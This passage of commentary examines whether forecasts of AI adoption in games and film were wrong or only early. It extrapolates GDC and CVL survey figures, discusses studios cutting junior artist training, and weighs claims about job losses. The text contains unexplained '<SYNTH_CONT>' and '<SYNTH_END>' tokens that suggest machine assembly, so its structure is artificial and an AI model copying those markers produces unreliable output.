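The adoption forecasts may plausibly be right but early, and a rough calculation shows how early. On the published figures, workplace use in games rose by three points in two years, and at that pace it would reach 64% in about 2034. Counting users GDC's old way, it rose by nine points and would reach 64% in the spring of 2027. Film firms, measured against CVL's 25%, would reach 72% in early 2029. New technologies rarely spread at a steady pace, and growth often speeds up midway, so the real dates could be sooner.

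But the dates were part of the forecasts. A studio that believed Katzenberg and so stopped training junior artists in 2023 would be short of animators now, even if he turns out to be right in 2033. Without their dates, most of the forecasts are only predictions that people will eventually use more AI, which hardly anyone disputed.

In the GDC data, the forecasts also look wrong rather than early. Much of the interest that workplaces had reported was gone by 2025 without turning into use, and a longer deadline wouldn't bring it back. If those workplaces had merely been slow, they should still have been interested a year later.

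More time won't make the claims about job losses right either. Most of the job losses in film production came before the tools were any good, so AI didn't cause the losses that people blamed on it in 2023, even if it removes many more jobs by 2030. If the high forecasts get more time, the low ones should too. Affleck's view that films will be among the last things AI replaces has held up for two years, but if AI improved enough to prove Russo right, that would count against Affleck.
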